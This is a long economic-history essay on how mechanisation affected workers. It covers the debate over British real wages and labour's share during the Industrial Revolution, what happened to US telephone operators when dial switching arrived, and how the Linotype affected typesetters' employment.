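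Acemoglu and Johnson review in detail the dispute over how much weight to give bread and flour in a cost-of-living index. Feinstein gave them about 30%. Gregory Clark, the most prominent optimist about wages in this period, at first gave them 18.5%, partly because he had averaged in a figure of 12.5% from a 1734 political pamphlet. Allen checked both weights by calculating how much wheat the country would have eaten under each. Compared with the wheat available, Clark's weight implied far too little and Feinstein's too much, so Allen chose a weight between them, much closer to Feinstein's. Clark later dropped the pamphlet and raised his own weight.

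Clark and Allen also disagreed about the price of bread. Recorded bread prices did not track wheat prices, so Clark concluded that bakers had lowered the quality, and he estimated the price of good bread from the price of wheat. Allen replied that the law defined a standard loaf and that better milling had made flour cheaper relative to wheat. If bread in the 1770s cost more than the records show, workers then were poorer and the later improvement was larger. Allen has the better evidence on bread because he uses prices that people paid for a known product. However, he accepted Clark's rent series, which records what tenants paid for charity-owned houses.

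Historians agree much more closely about money wages than about prices, so most of the gap between the optimists' and pessimists' estimates of real wages comes from prices. Between 1815 and 1851 real wages rose by 51% on Clark's figures, 25% on Allen's and 21% on Feinstein's.

Many old records give a day's wage, so estimating annual income from them requires guessing how many days people worked. Humphries and Weisdorf, in *Unreal Wages?*, avoided this by using payments to workers hired for a whole year. This removes one large uncertainty but adds another, because workers on annual contracts did not face the idle weeks that croppers and threshers did. If annual pay rose partly because people worked more days, the increase also overstates how much better off they were.

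Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, compares the main real-wage series over the same sixty years. The last column here converts each sixty-year total into the gain over a forty-year career at the same average rate.

| Series | Growth in real wages, 1780–1840 | Gain over 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| Feinstein | 12% | 8% |
| Feinstein's wages with Allen's prices | 18% | 12% |
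| Workers on annual contracts | 35% | 22% |
| Clark | 46.5% | 29% |

Estimates of wage growth have changed a lot since 1983, when Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson thought real wages had nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850. Allen (2005), in *Capital Accumulation, Technological Change, and the Distribution of Income*, notes that each major revision after theirs found slower growth, and that estimates of national output had fallen in the same way. Clark's work and the annual-contract series have since raised the wage estimates again. Geary and Stark (2004), in *Trends in real wages during the industrial revolution*, built new indices for Ireland, which was then part of the United Kingdom, and their revised UK index shows wages starting to rise earlier. Even the most optimistic series in the table shows wages rising by less than a third over forty years.

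### Two periods in the British record

Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, compared Feinstein's wage estimates with estimates of national output. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46% and the real wage by 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and the real wage by 123%. He called the first period "Engels' pause" after Friedrich Engels, who described rich industrialists and poor workers in *The Condition of the Working Class in England in 1844*.

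| Period | Output per worker, growth per year | Real wage, growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

Wages kept up with output before 1800, when neither grew much. Over the next thirty years wages did not grow, while output per worker grew by about a fifth. After 1830 wages rose, but for a while more slowly than output.

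To trace the income that workers did not receive, Allen estimated total wages and land rents and treated the rest of national income as profit. By his estimates, labour's share fell from about 60% in the late eighteenth century to around half by the middle of the nineteenth, then climbed back by 1900. Capital's share rose from about 20% to over 40%, while landlords' share fell throughout. The profit rate, a year's profit divided by the value of the capital, rose from near 10% to more than 20%.

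The labour share equals the average wage divided by output per worker, so it follows from the other two numbers. For example, a worker in 1780 who produces £50 a year and earns £30 has a share of 60%. If output per worker rises by 46% and the wage by 12%, a worker in 1840 produces £73 and earns £33.60, and the share falls to 46%. If output then rises by 90% and the wage by 123%, a worker in 1900 produces £139 and earns £75, and the share recovers to 54%.

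Crafts found mistakes in the best-known pair of numbers, a 46% rise in output per worker and a 12% rise in wages. Allen's method gives 39% for output per worker, and the wage series he used in his calculations rose by 18%. With those figures, a worker in 1840 produced £69.50 and earned £35.40, a share of 51%. This fits Allen's own estimate of "around one half" better than the published numbers do. The pause remains but is shallower, and writers who quote 46% and 12%, as Carl Frey did in a 2019 book on automation, overstate it.

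### Why profits rose first and wages later

Allen explains the pause with a model of the whole economy whose inputs are labour, capital and land. In the model, technical progress has the same effect as adding workers. The model assumes that capital and labour were poor substitutes in Britain in these years. Allen estimates that in 1810, a 10% rise in wages relative to the cost of capital would have led employers to use only about 2% more capital per worker. Most trades still had only one practical way of working, and each new job in a town required a house, a street and a drain. The model also assumes that only property owners saved, which is consistent with surviving household budgets, in which workers saved nothing on average.

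A hypothetical weaving shed shows how progress can hold down wages under these conditions. Ten weavers work ten looms. An improvement lets one weaver mind two looms, but the shed still has ten, so five weavers would be enough. All ten compete for the five jobs, their pay falls, and the owner earns more from each loom. He spends part of his profit on new looms. When he has twenty, he needs all ten weavers again, and each makes twice as much cloth as before. He can no longer hold down their pay, because every weaver who quits leaves two looms idle.

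In the national version, the sequence has four steps:

1. Technical progress speeds up from 0.4% a year before 1801 to 1.3% a year afterwards, so the effective workforce (the number of workers multiplied by what progress has added to each) grows faster than the stock of capital.
2. Capital becomes scarce, so its return rises, profits take a larger part of national income, and real wages stall.
3. Capitalists save about a fifth of their profits and landlords about a seventh of their rents. When income shifts towards profits, the country therefore saves and invests more.
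4. Capital catches up with the effective workforce. From then on, higher productivity raises wages as well as output.

The growth rates for workers and capital in Crafts's calculations allow a rough check of the first and last steps. Adding Allen's rate of progress to the growth rate of the number of workers gives the growth rate of the effective workforce.

| Period | Workers | Technical progress | Effective workforce | Capital |
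|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1770–1800 | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| 1800–1830 | 1.3% | 1.3% | 2.6% | 1.7% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.3% | 1.4% | 2.7% | 2.9% |

Capital fell behind by nearly one percentage point a year for thirty years and then began to catch up, as the model requires. The savings rule also gives sensible results when applied to the income shares in Allen's data, implying investment of 7.6% of national income in 1800 and 10.4% in 1860. Actual investment rose from about 6% in 1760 to 11% in the 1830s and 1840s.

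Ricardo had relied on the same process, and Allen's savings rate can be applied to Ricardo's example of the capitalist with £20,000. If the capitalist saves a fifth of his profits and spends all the savings on hiring, the wage fund recovers in about 16 years. If he spends half of the savings on more machines, it takes about 29 years. Both estimates are probably too short, because Allen's rate includes money for replacing worn-out equipment.

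Allen then changed the model's historical inputs to see what the pause depended on. When productivity growth stayed at its old pace, the model produced no growth and no rise in inequality. When productivity grew faster but population did not increase, output and wages rose almost together, without a pause. So in the model the pause required both new technology and a growing population. Population kept growing at a similar rate after 1860, when wages were rising quickly, so population growth alone was not enough to hold wages down.

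The model partly supports both the workers who resisted machinery and their opponents. In it, invention helped to start the wage stagnation, which McCulloch and Senior had not expected. But investment ended the stagnation, so John Maxwell's idea of taxing power looms would probably have prolonged it. Allen also argues that wages could not have risen in line with productivity, because property owners needed the extra income to pay for the new capital. This holds only if nobody else could have supplied the savings. Better-paid workers might have begun to save, and a government that was not borrowing heavily for a war would have left more for builders and manufacturers.

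### Did labour's share fall at all?

Crafts accepts that workers' living standards rose slowly, but he denies that capitalists gained at workers' expense. His main objection is that wages should be compared with the prices of what workers bought to measure their living standards, but with the prices of what they made to measure their share of national income. He calls the second measure the real product wage.

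Suppose a mill worker makes 10 yards of cloth a day, which sell for 10 shillings, and earns 6 shillings. Then his output doubles and the price of cloth halves, so 20 yards sell for 10 shillings and he still earns 6. His share of the takings is still 60%, and his wage now buys 12 yards of cloth instead of 6. But if bread still costs the same, he can't buy any more of it. The whole gain has gone to the customers, and many of the customers for British cotton lived abroad. Between 1801 and 1840, the quantity of imports that a given amount of British exports would buy fell by 44%.

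Allen had to use the prices of what workers consumed, because nobody had yet estimated a yearly price index for everything Britain produced. Stephen Broadberry and his co-workers supplied one in 2015. Using that index, Crafts finds that labour's share of national income rose slightly.

| Year | Allen | Crafts | Clark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 55.8% | 55.8% | 57.7% |
| 1820 | 48.3% | 59.0% | 60.9% |
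| 1840 | 49.0% | 59.2% | 64.5% |
| 1860 | 44.4% | 60.2% | 65.1% |

Most of the gap between Allen's and Crafts's estimates comes from this choice. Putting consumer prices into Crafts's formula gives a labour share of about 51% in 1840, close to Allen's 49%. Capital's share still rises in Crafts's version, from 17% in 1770 to 31% in 1860, but landowners' share falls by nearly the same amount, from 22% to 8.5%. Crafts describes this as a transfer from the old rich to the new.

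Allen has one answer that doesn't depend on a price index. In money terms, labour's share still fell from 50% in 1801 to 45% in 1841, using Feinstein's wages and an older estimate of national income. The decline is modest and depends on that older estimate. But Crafts cites a study that Allen published in 2019, based on tables that contemporaries drew up of the numbers and incomes of each social class. In those tables, labour's share is 56.6% in both 1798 and 1846. The evidence now leans against a large fall.

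This weakens Allen's model more than his description of wages. He set the model's parameters so that labour's share would fall by ten percentage points between 1770 and 1860, and his claim that capital and labour were poor substitutes follows from that fall. If labour's share was stable, the claim loses most of its support. Allen found that the model worked almost as well when he reset its parameters using Clark's wages, but labour's share still fell in his version of Clark's figures.

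Crafts thinks the real puzzle is why there were so few gains to share. He estimates that total factor productivity growth, the part of output growth that extra workers, capital and land don't account for, was only 0.38% a year between 1800 and 1830, compared with Allen's figure of 0.69%. Textiles, metals and machine-making still employed only 13.4% of workers in 1851, and most farms and services changed little. Steam engines added about 0.02 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker between 1800 and 1830, and their largest contribution came after 1850. The machines that ruined the handloom weavers were too small a part of the economy in 1820 to raise or lower the average wage much.

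People now bring this history into arguments about AI. In August 2025 the commentator James Pethokoukis cited the pause in the Washington Post, and ITIF, a Washington think tank, published a reply. *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI* calls the story "at best contested and, at worst, simply wrong". The story is contested, particularly on the labour share, but "simply wrong" is too strong for living standards, because even on Crafts's figures the average worker's earnings bought only 5% more in 1830 than in 1800.

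### War, harvests and population

Average wage records don't show why wages stagnated. Britain was at war with France for most of the years from 1793 to 1815, and several harvests failed. Joel Mokyr and Eugene Savin argued in 1976 that expensive food kept real wages low in those years. From 1815, the Corn Laws restricted grain imports and kept food prices up until Parliament repealed them in 1846. Allen thinks these events were incidental because his model reproduces the pause without them. But that doesn't show that they had no effect, especially since he chose the model's rate of technical progress to match recorded output.

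War with France and expensive food probably explain some of the bad years but not the length of the pause. If the war had been the main cause, wages should have recovered soon after it ended, but on Crafts's figures real earnings in 1830 were only 4% higher than in 1810. The Corn Laws could have prolonged the pause by keeping food expensive, but earnings rose by 11% in the 1830s, when the laws were still in force.

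Population growth is a more plausible cause of the slow rise in wages. The population grew by 0.36% a year between 1700 and 1770 and by 1.13% a year over the next half-century. Before industrialisation, a rate much above 0.4% or 0.5% had pushed wages down, because more people were working the same land. Crafts calculates that under pre-industrial conditions the extra people would have cut real wages by about a quarter by 1820. Instead, real wages rose by 12% between 1770 and 1820. Crafts and Mills (2022), in *Considering the counterfactual*, estimate that after 1760 the economy could absorb population growth of 1.5% a year without a fall in wages, and they attribute the slow growth of pay largely to sudden increases in population.

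By this calculation, an average worker in 1820 earned about 50% more than he would have if the old economy had had to support the same population. This considerably supports the economists who expected machinery to help workers, although the workers would not have noticed the gain, because people don't compare their pay with what they would have earned in a poorer economy. The calculation attributes all of the economy's new capacity, including better farming, to machines. It also assumes that industry did not cause the population growth. If industrial jobs encouraged people to marry younger and have more children, industry caused some of the downward pressure on wages.

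### One average, two regions

Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda (2020), in *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution*, accept that the national real wage was flat between 1760 and 1830, with money wages and prices both up by about 50%. But they argue that this average combines rising real wages in industrialising counties with falling real wages in agricultural ones. In their data on 41 English counties, farm labourers' money wages rose by 80–90% in the first group and by only 15–25% in the second. Prices were similar across the country, so the 50% price rise applies to both groups, and real wages rose by 20–27% in the first and fell by 17–23% in the second. Northern counties that had been among the worst paid in the 1760s were among the best paid by the 1830s.

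Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda (2023) explain this by skill and cheap labour. Textile machinery went to places with low wages and plenty of clockmakers, toolmakers and other metalworkers, and the older cloth districts of the south lost their industry. In their 2020 draft, the three wrote that southern real wages had "collapsed", which they changed to "declined" in the published version.

Their evidence fits the parish reports of women who had lost their spinning and found nothing to replace it, and William Cunningham's account of distressed cloth workers moving from the West of England to Yorkshire. Their description of the flat national wage as a "statistical artefact" is harder to accept. The average is a fair measure for the whole country but a poor guide to any one county, because a labourer in Lancashire gained while one in Wiltshire lost. Even within Lancashire, the farm labourer was gaining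 while the handloom weaver's pay collapsed. The weavers could therefore be right to blame the loom even though their enemies could correctly point to rising wages all around them.

### The pause and a working life

A forecast about workers as a whole needs a time span, and the most natural one is a career. Crafts's figures for average real earnings show how much it mattered when a person started work. They use Allen's price basket, which puts them at the pessimistic end of the debate.

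| Started work | Forty years later | Rise in average real earnings |
|---|---|---|
| 1770 | 1810 | 10% |
| 1780 | 1820 | 6% |
| 1790 | 1830 | 5% |
| 1800 | 1840 | 16% |
| 1810 | 1850 | 36% |
| 1820 | 1860 | 39% |

Somebody who started work in 1790 could have retired without seeing average pay improve noticeably. The averages cover all manual workers, so they don't show what individuals gained from experience or lost by having to change trades. The early rows would look better with Clark's prices, but no series shows wage growth before 1830 similar to that after 1840.

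Average earnings rose by 30% between 1830 and 1850, so wages began to improve earlier in the lives of the Luddites' children than a recovery date of 1850 implies. A boy born in 1811, when the frame-breaking began, was 19 when the rise started, while his father, if he was 30 in 1811, was nearly 50.

Most of the leading economists who predicted the general wage did not expect it to rise. Allen notes that Ricardo, Malthus and Marx all thought real wages would stay roughly constant as capitalism developed. Ricardo and Malthus expected population growth to use up any gain, and Marx expected machines to keep down the demand for labour. That forecast, if made in 1800, was close to right for thirty years. By the time Engels published his book in 1845, it had been right for long enough to look like a law, but the real wage more than doubled over the rest of the century. McCulloch, who in 1821 expected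 displaced workers to recover, was closer to right about the direction of wages. Average earnings rose by a third over the next thirty years, but by only about 2% in the first ten, so a man who was 50 in 1821 had seen little of the rise by the time he was 60.

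## Linked census records: telephone operators

National averages can recover while displaced workers do not, and weavers' wage records don't cover those who left weaving. Learning what happened to these workers requires finding the same person in two different years. Economists have done this for American telephone operators, whose work dial telephones took over one city at a time from 1919.

Telephone operators connected each call by plugging wires into sockets on a switchboard. AT&T ran most of the country's telephones through regional subsidiaries called the Bell companies. By 1920 it was the largest US employer, and about half its workers were operators. Nearly all of these operators were young, white, American-born women. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, estimate that about 14% of such women born around 1900 worked as operators at some point between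 1910 and 1940.

### What people expected of the dial

According to *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021), AT&T's engineers forecast in 1917 that automatic switching would cut the number of operators the company needed by 70–80%. The company worried more about a shortage of workers than a surplus. As late as 1930 it estimated internally that if the telephone network kept growing at the same rate, it would in a few years need most of the young women in American cities as operators. Growth slowed almost at once. *The Telephone and Telegraph Workers* (Kravit, 1935) reports that the Bell companies cut their workforce from 364,045 in 1929 to 248,497 in 1933. The pamphlet is hostile to the company and doesn't separate the effect of automatic switching from that of the Great Depression.

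Operators showed that they could resist in April 1919, when a strike brought business in New England to a standstill and won their demands in under a week, according to Mass Moments, a Massachusetts history site. AT&T installed its first dial telephones that November, in Norfolk, Virginia. In the early 1920s company unions replaced the operators' independent ones, so the women had no union of their own while the dial spread through the Bell system.

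There is only weak evidence that AT&T automated to get rid of troublesome workers. Cities where operators had unionised by 1920 were about nine percentage points more likely to have dial service by 1940, but a past strike made no clear difference, and a city's population explained far more than either.

Public alarm grew with each conversion because local newspapers usually reported the job losses. Congress eventually held hearings at which AT&T executives faced the operators' unions. A 1940 statement predicted that "in a few years" telephone service would be "thoroughly and completely mechanized".

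The reassuring forecast rested on staff turnover, which a 1930 AT&T memo on the dial and employment put at up to 40% a year. If 40% of an exchange's operators left each year and nobody replaced them, 60% would remain after one year, 36% after two and 22% after three. Preparing an exchange for dial took two to three years, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics (1932) calculated that about two-thirds of operators' jobs would eventually be lost. In theory, then, a company could make the reduction without dismissing anyone.

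The Bureau followed one exchange through the change. Trainees are included in the operators here.

| Year | Telephones on dial | Operators | Local calls per month | Installation and maintenance men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1925 | 0% | 288 | 3.4 million | 13 |
| 1926 | 0% | 279 | 3.6 million | 13 |
| 1927 | 98% | 187 | 3.4 million | 29 |
| 1928 | 98% | 157 | 4.2 million | 19 |
| 1929 | 98% | 129 | 4.0 million | 18 |
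| 1930 | 98% | 124 | 4.0 million | 25 |

The largest fall in a single year was 33%, so resignations at the usual rate of 40% could have covered the whole reduction, though they may not have. The Bureau noted that exchanges needed extra operators while they prepared for the dial, which meant hiring women for jobs that were about to end. The 40% rate was also an average of girls who left after a few months and women who had made switchboard work their career, and turnover could do little to protect the jobs of the second group.

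The Bureau's best-known figure is 69,421, the number of additional operators the Bell companies would have needed in 1930 if each operator had handled only as many calls as in 1921. Most of these were jobs never created rather than jobs lost. The census counted 135,000 operators in the telephone industry in 1920 and 182,000 in 1930, so the occupation grew by a third while nearly a third of telephones were converted to dial. ETHW's *Telephone Operators* puts the peak at more than 350,000 in the late 1940s. Predictions in the 1920s that the dial would soon abolish the occupation were wrong nationally for a generation, though they were right about local switchboards in one city after another.

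### A comparison city by city

Each local exchange converted separately. The final step, which Feigenbaum and Gross call a cutover, was to cut the wires to the old switchboards and connect them to the machines, and it took a few minutes. They collected cutover dates from an AT&T list and more than 26,000 newspaper pages, and focused on 2,846 cities with no more than 100,000 people in 1920, where the whole city usually converted at once. Of these, 261 had converted by April 1940.

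The comparison works because similar cities switched to dial at very different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, and Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, switched in March 1939. If young women's employment fell in Lawrence in the 1920s but not in Lowell, dial would be a plausible cause, since a national recession would have hit both. Using hundreds of cities reduces the influence of chance differences between any two. Larger cities converted earlier, so Feigenbaum and Gross also allow for different trends in cities of different sizes, and they check that employment followed similar trends before the cutovers.

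The number of young operators fell by 50–80% as soon as a city converted to dial, and it did not recover. The whole operating force, including older women, fell by less, nearly half, because the machines handled only local calls and companies kept experienced staff for long-distance, information and emergency services. AT&T's engineers had therefore predicted the dial's effect on an exchange roughly correctly, though their estimates were a little high for smaller cities.

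### Finding the same woman twice

Most studies that follow people through old censuses cover only men, because women took new surnames when they married. A researcher looking for a woman under her old surname either fails to find her or finds somebody else. Feigenbaum and Gross give the example of Daisy Fay, who becomes Daisy Buchanan in *The Great Gatsby*.

Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees to link operators from one census to the next. The trees came from FamilySearch, a public genealogy website whose users, mostly descendants, build a page for each ancestor and attach her census entries, whatever name she was using. Feigenbaum and Gross began with 157,293 operators from the censuses of 1920 and 1930. They found more than a third of them on the site, and about half of those also had an entry from the next census attached. This gave them 27,473 women, about one in six of the original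 group.

For most of these operators they also found other working women in the same neighbourhood, of similar age and the same race, marital status and so on. They could then measure the gap between the operators and these neighbours ten years later, and compare its size in cities that had converted in the meantime with that in cities that had not.

In cities without the dial, operators were 25 percentage points more likely than their neighbours to be telephone operators a decade later, compared with 16 points in cities that converted. So about three in four operators would have left the job within ten years anyway, and the dial displaced roughly nine more in every hundred.

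The table shows where those women went. Each figure is the effect of dial service per 100 operators, and the "any other job" column is calculated from the other columns.

| Age at first census | Still a telephone company operator | Other telephone or switchboard job | Any other job | Not working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16–20 | −5.0 | +1.3 | −0.4 | +4.1 |
| 21–25 | −7.4 | +1.4 | +3.4 | +2.6 |
| 26 and over | −13.9 | +2.5 | +4.8 | +6.6 |
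| All | −8.7 | +1.4 | +3.1 | +4.2 |

The losses were heaviest among women over 25, and about half of those displaced ended up with no paid work. The rise in not working is less certain for younger women and loses statistical significance in the strictest comparison. In every age group, the dial removed about a third of the operators who would otherwise have stayed. Older women lost more because far more of them would have stayed, about 40 in 100 compared with 17 in 100 teenagers.

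Operators in converted cities who kept working were ten percentage points more likely than those in unconverted cities to have moved to a lower-paying occupation, and their occupations typically paid about 5% less on average. The study's text describes a 5% fall alongside an 8% rise for operators elsewhere, which suggests a gap of 13 points, but the regression behind it implies that operators in unconverted cities were 8% ahead of their neighbours and those in converted cities about 2% ahead. These figures are based on what each occupation typically paid women in 1940, the first year the census asked about income, and the individual women's earnings are unknown.

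A company official who predicted that ordinary turnover would absorb most of the change would have been correct, because most operators left within ten years with or without the dial. A single woman of thirty who predicted that the dial would end the only career open to her could also have been correct. Their forecasts conflict only if he meant that nobody would be hurt or she meant that every operator would be.

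### What the census could not record

The census is taken only every ten years, so a woman who lost her job in 1924, spent two years looking for work and was typing in an office by 1930 appears in these data only as someone who changed occupation. A small survey fills some of this gap. In 1933 the Women's Bureau, part of the US Department of Labor, published a study by Ethel Best of 78 operators displaced in two cities, which Feigenbaum and Gross summarise. A year later the telephone company had taken back 18 of them, and 33 had jobs in other industries, including ten in shops, eight in offices and seven at private switchboards. The other 27, about a third, had no job listed. Many of the 78 had been unemployed for a time and then earned less than before. The survey is too small to generalise from and dates from the Depression, but it suggests that short-term losses were much larger than the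 ten-year comparison shows.

Marriage makes the figures hard to interpret. Roughly four in five of the linked unmarried operators aged 16–20 had married by the next census, and most employers and families at the time expected a wife to stop working. The switch to dial had no detectable effect on marriage among younger women. Older single operators may have become somewhat more likely to marry after a cutover, but the estimate is barely significant. If the effect is real, the data don't show whether these women were glad to leave work or married because they had lost their wages.

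The five-sixths of operators missing from the sample are a more serious concern. Linked women were no more likely to come from converted cities than from others, and Feigenbaum and Gross weight their sample to resemble all operators in age, marital status and other traits at the first census. But descendants build most family trees, so an operator who never married and had no children is less likely to have a page. Such women were also the most likely to stay at the switchboard for life. Weighting on traits at the first census can't fully correct for what happened to them later, so the true harm to career operators may be larger than the estimate.

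The choice of cities and years also limits the findings. The incumbents in the sample lived in places of 100,000 people or fewer. Displaced operators in big cities, where exchanges converted gradually, may have found it easier to transfer to another switchboard. Half the comparison covers the 1930s, when telephone companies were dismissing operators in unconverted cities too, so the dial may look less harmful than it would have in a normal decade.

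Modern studies of declining occupations, which can follow workers through much better records, agree that incumbents lose. *Answering the Call of Automation* (2020), an earlier version of Feigenbaum and Gross's study, reviews this research, including work by Per-Anders Edin and co-authors on occupational decline in Sweden. The studies broadly find that workers in shrinking occupations lose both earnings and employment, and that younger or less skilled workers lose more. Among telephone operators, older workers lost more, and Anders Humlum's study of industrial robots also found the losses concentrated among older displaced workers. It seems unwise to assume that either the young or the old always lose the most. Operators' losses depended on who had expected to stay, and in an occupation that people enter for life, the young have the most years to lose.

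### The women who came after

In the 1920s and 1930s people also worried about girls who had not yet started work. Dial telephones took away one of the most common first jobs for young women. When a city switched to them, about 2% of all the jobs held there by young, white, American-born women disappeared.

Yet the share of these women in work did not fall measurably. The best estimate is a rise of 0.03 percentage points, although the operator jobs lost were equal to 0.66% of the whole group. The 95% range is wide, from a fall of about 0.8 points to a rise of about 0.9, so the employment figures alone do not quite rule out that other work replaced none of the lost jobs.

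The jobs women took instead make the optimistic reading more likely. After a cutover, restaurant work's share of young women's jobs rose by 0.8 percentage points, and that of typing and secretarial work rose by 0.5. Some increase is automatic, since when one share falls the others must rise. But if would-be operators had simply spread across existing occupations, restaurants would have gained less than 0.1 points and secretarial work about 0.2. The growth was concentrated in jobs that hired the same sort of worker.

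Some of the new jobs were worse than the old ones. Women aged 21–25 moved about equally into offices, where pay was similar to an operator's, and restaurants, where it was lower. Teenagers went mostly to restaurants, and the typical pay of their occupations fell by about 2%. Direct evidence on wages is limited. Feigenbaum and Gross find no clear fall, but they cannot rule out a change of 10% in either direction.

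This recovery did not follow the steps that McCulloch had described a century earlier. Telephone service did not get cheaper. AT&T typically used the cost of the new equipment to justify higher rates, and dialling saved a business less than an hour and a half per telephone each year. The change also created few jobs for women elsewhere in the telephone industry, since the technicians who maintained the machines were mostly men. Most of the extra secretarial work was in local industries that had not employed a typist or secretary before. A doctor might hire a stenographer to take notes on patients, and "medical stenographer" became a job title in these years. Feigenbaum and Gross suggest that some employers had already wanted such workers but had been competing for them with the telephone company. This is the clearest historical case so far of new tasks absorbing a displaced group, and it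 took years, whereas Britain's cloth workers had waited decades.

In cities where the Depression began most severely, young women's employment did fall after a cutover, and the drop was larger where the slump was deeper. New demand was also weaker in manufacturing cities, where most of the work went to men. Clague blamed machines for the unemployment of the 1930s, while Lonigan blamed the economy's failure to create new jobs. In the worst-hit cities each had part of the explanation, because the same switching equipment did newcomers little harm where demand was ordinary but considerable harm where it was weak.

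### Why the dial took until 1978

Almon Strowger, a Kansas City undertaker, invented automatic switching in 1889. He is said to have suspected that the local operator, a competitor's wife, was diverting his calls. The last manual Bell exchange, on Santa Catalina Island in California, became automatic on 4 June 1978, so the congressional prediction of 1940 was off by nearly four decades.

AT&T had most of what a firm would need to automate quickly, including its own equipment factory, plenty of capital and a strong reason to do it. A network of 45,000 subscribers has more than a billion possible connections, so manual switching became slower and more expensive as cities grew. But Feigenbaum and Gross show that almost everything else in the business had developed around the operator, who timed calls for billing, helped people who had the wrong number and understood callers who asked for an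 exchange by name. To replace her, AT&T needed new telephones, directories, accounts and repair staff, and customers had to learn to dial. The dial also needed letters so that callers could enter the name of an exchange.

Their model shows how this can block a machine that does its own task well. Suppose automatic switching would save 5 cents on each of several activities, such as billing, but running an activity by hand alongside an automatic switch wastes 6 cents. Converting only the switching would lose a cent on every activity, so the firm would refuse the machine even if it were free. Converting the activities too would save 5 cents on the switching and 5 on each activity, and avoid the 6-cent waste. But the firm would then have to pay for new equipment everywhere, which is worthwhile only if the market is large or the technology is good enough. Large cities could justify that expense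 long before small towns could.

This made it fairly easy to predict the order in which cities would convert, though very hard to predict the dates. In 1917 AT&T's engineers recommended the dial for large cities and manual service for small ones, and larger cities did convert first. But the pace depended on later improvements in equipment, how fast each town grew, and the separate decisions of two dozen operating companies. Investment also slowed in the Depression, and wartime limits on copper stopped installations almost completely. The Bell system was 32% dial in 1930 and 60% in 1940, and converting the remaining 40% took another 38 years.

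The Lowell exchange kept its switchboards for fourteen years after the news in December 1924 that Lawrence had converted to dial. A Lowell operator who read that news could reasonably have expected to lose her job within a year or two, but most of the women she worked with would have left anyway by the time the switchboards were removed.

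## Union records and contracts: typesetters in two waves of machinery

Unlike the telephone operators, American typesetters had a strong union when new machines arrived. The International Typographical Union (ITU) was one of the oldest in the country. The Linotype came in the late 1880s, and punched tape, photography and computers followed after the Second World War. Both times, members feared that lower-paid workers at a keyboard would replace them. This mostly did not happen in the 1890s, but it did in the 1970s.

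### What people expected of the Linotype

A typesetter, or compositor, picked metal letters out of a case one at a time to build up a page, and put them back afterwards. The method had hardly changed in four hundred years. A Linotype operator typed at a keyboard while the machine cast each line as a single bar of metal. Printers measured output in ems, a unit of type area. According to Barnett's *Chapters on Machinery and Labor* (1926), the main study of the change, a hand compositor set about 1,000 ems an hour and a practised Linotype operator 4,000 to 5,000.

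Employers were confident that this would do little harm. In a May 1889 statement reprinted in the Alexander S. Lawson Archive's *May 26*, Theodore De Vinne, a leading New York printer, called it absurd to think that machines would ever drive out "any large body of good workmen". He said that an invention that put one man out of work for a time eventually made work for two or more, and that the loudest complaints came from men who were no good at the machines.

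Printers were also calm at first. Alexander S. Lawson Archive's *October 12* quotes a trade-press remark from about 1890 that they were not greatly alarmed, since nobody had yet devised a machine that could think. Publishers were unsure which machine to buy. Their association tested three in Chicago in October 1891 and preferred the Rogers Typograph, which was slower than the Linotype but ran for five days without a mechanic. By 1904, however, nearly nine in ten of the typesetting machines that ITU branches reported were Linotypes.

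The mood had changed by 1893. An editorial in the May issue of the *Inland Printer* told readers to consider how many of their fellow printers would lose their craft in the coming decade. It added that the typesetting machine could no more be legislated out of existence than the sewing machine. In London, the socialist writer Edward Aveling had already reported that anybody who could read and spell could learn the Linotype in a few minutes, though working it fast took intelligence and practice. Printers were in trouble if ease of learning mattered more than speed.

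The economist John Hobson was the most careful of the forecasters. In March 1893 he wrote that halving the price of one kind of goods might triple or quadruple sales, while halving the price of another might raise them by only a fifth, so nobody could work out in advance whether a machine would add or remove jobs. This was less useful to a worried compositor than De Vinne's assurance, but it identified that the outcome would depend on how much sales rose when prices fell.

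### How many jobs the Linotype took

Barnett estimated how many hand compositors the machines could have replaced. About 7,500 Linotypes were running in the United States and Canada at the start of 1904, with roughly three operators to every two machines. Each operator set four times as much type an hour as a hand compositor but worked eight hours a day instead of ten, so he did the daily work of 3.2 men. Together, the operators did the work of about 36,000 hand compositors (7,500 × 1.5 × 3.2). Nearly all of the 11,000 or so operators were printers themselves, so subtracting them leaves a possible loss of about 25,000 jobs, assuming no increase in printing.

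The actual loss was much smaller. Fifteen New York offices that installed 293 machines went from 1,512 printers to 968, a fall of 36%, or fewer than two men for each machine. The 1895 count also lists 396 substitutes, who filled in for absent printers, but it includes them only for the period before the machines came, so it may miss some of the losses. The cuts were deeper in Melbourne, where *The Age* went at once from 120 staff to 44 when Linotypes arrived during the depression of the 1890s, according to the Old Treasury Building, a museum there.

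The worst years for American typesetters were 1894 to 1896, when business was depressed and the makers built almost a third of the Linotypes they would produce by 1903. Barnett thought unemployment could not be reliably estimated. The ITU paid no unemployment benefit, but regular printers gave up some of their days to men without jobs, and several city branches limited everyone to five days a week.

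Demand for typesetting then grew, and after 1897 the extra work more than made up for the labour saved. Small papers had been filling their columns with ready-made plates of text bought from outside, and most offices dropped these once setting type was cheap. Editors threw away finished copy more readily, and publishers competed by making their papers bigger. Printers and publishers generally believed that newspaper offices that had installed Linotypes around 1895 employed as many printers by 1900 as they had before.

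Barnett noticed that compositors benefited from this growth because newspapers became longer. Had publishers instead cut their prices and sold more copies of the same paper, the men who ran the presses would have gained and the compositors would not, because a page takes the same work to set however many copies are printed. McCulloch's argument that cheaper goods re-employ displaced workers therefore holds only if the extra sales require more of the mechanized task. In weaving they always did, because every extra yard needed somebody to weave it.

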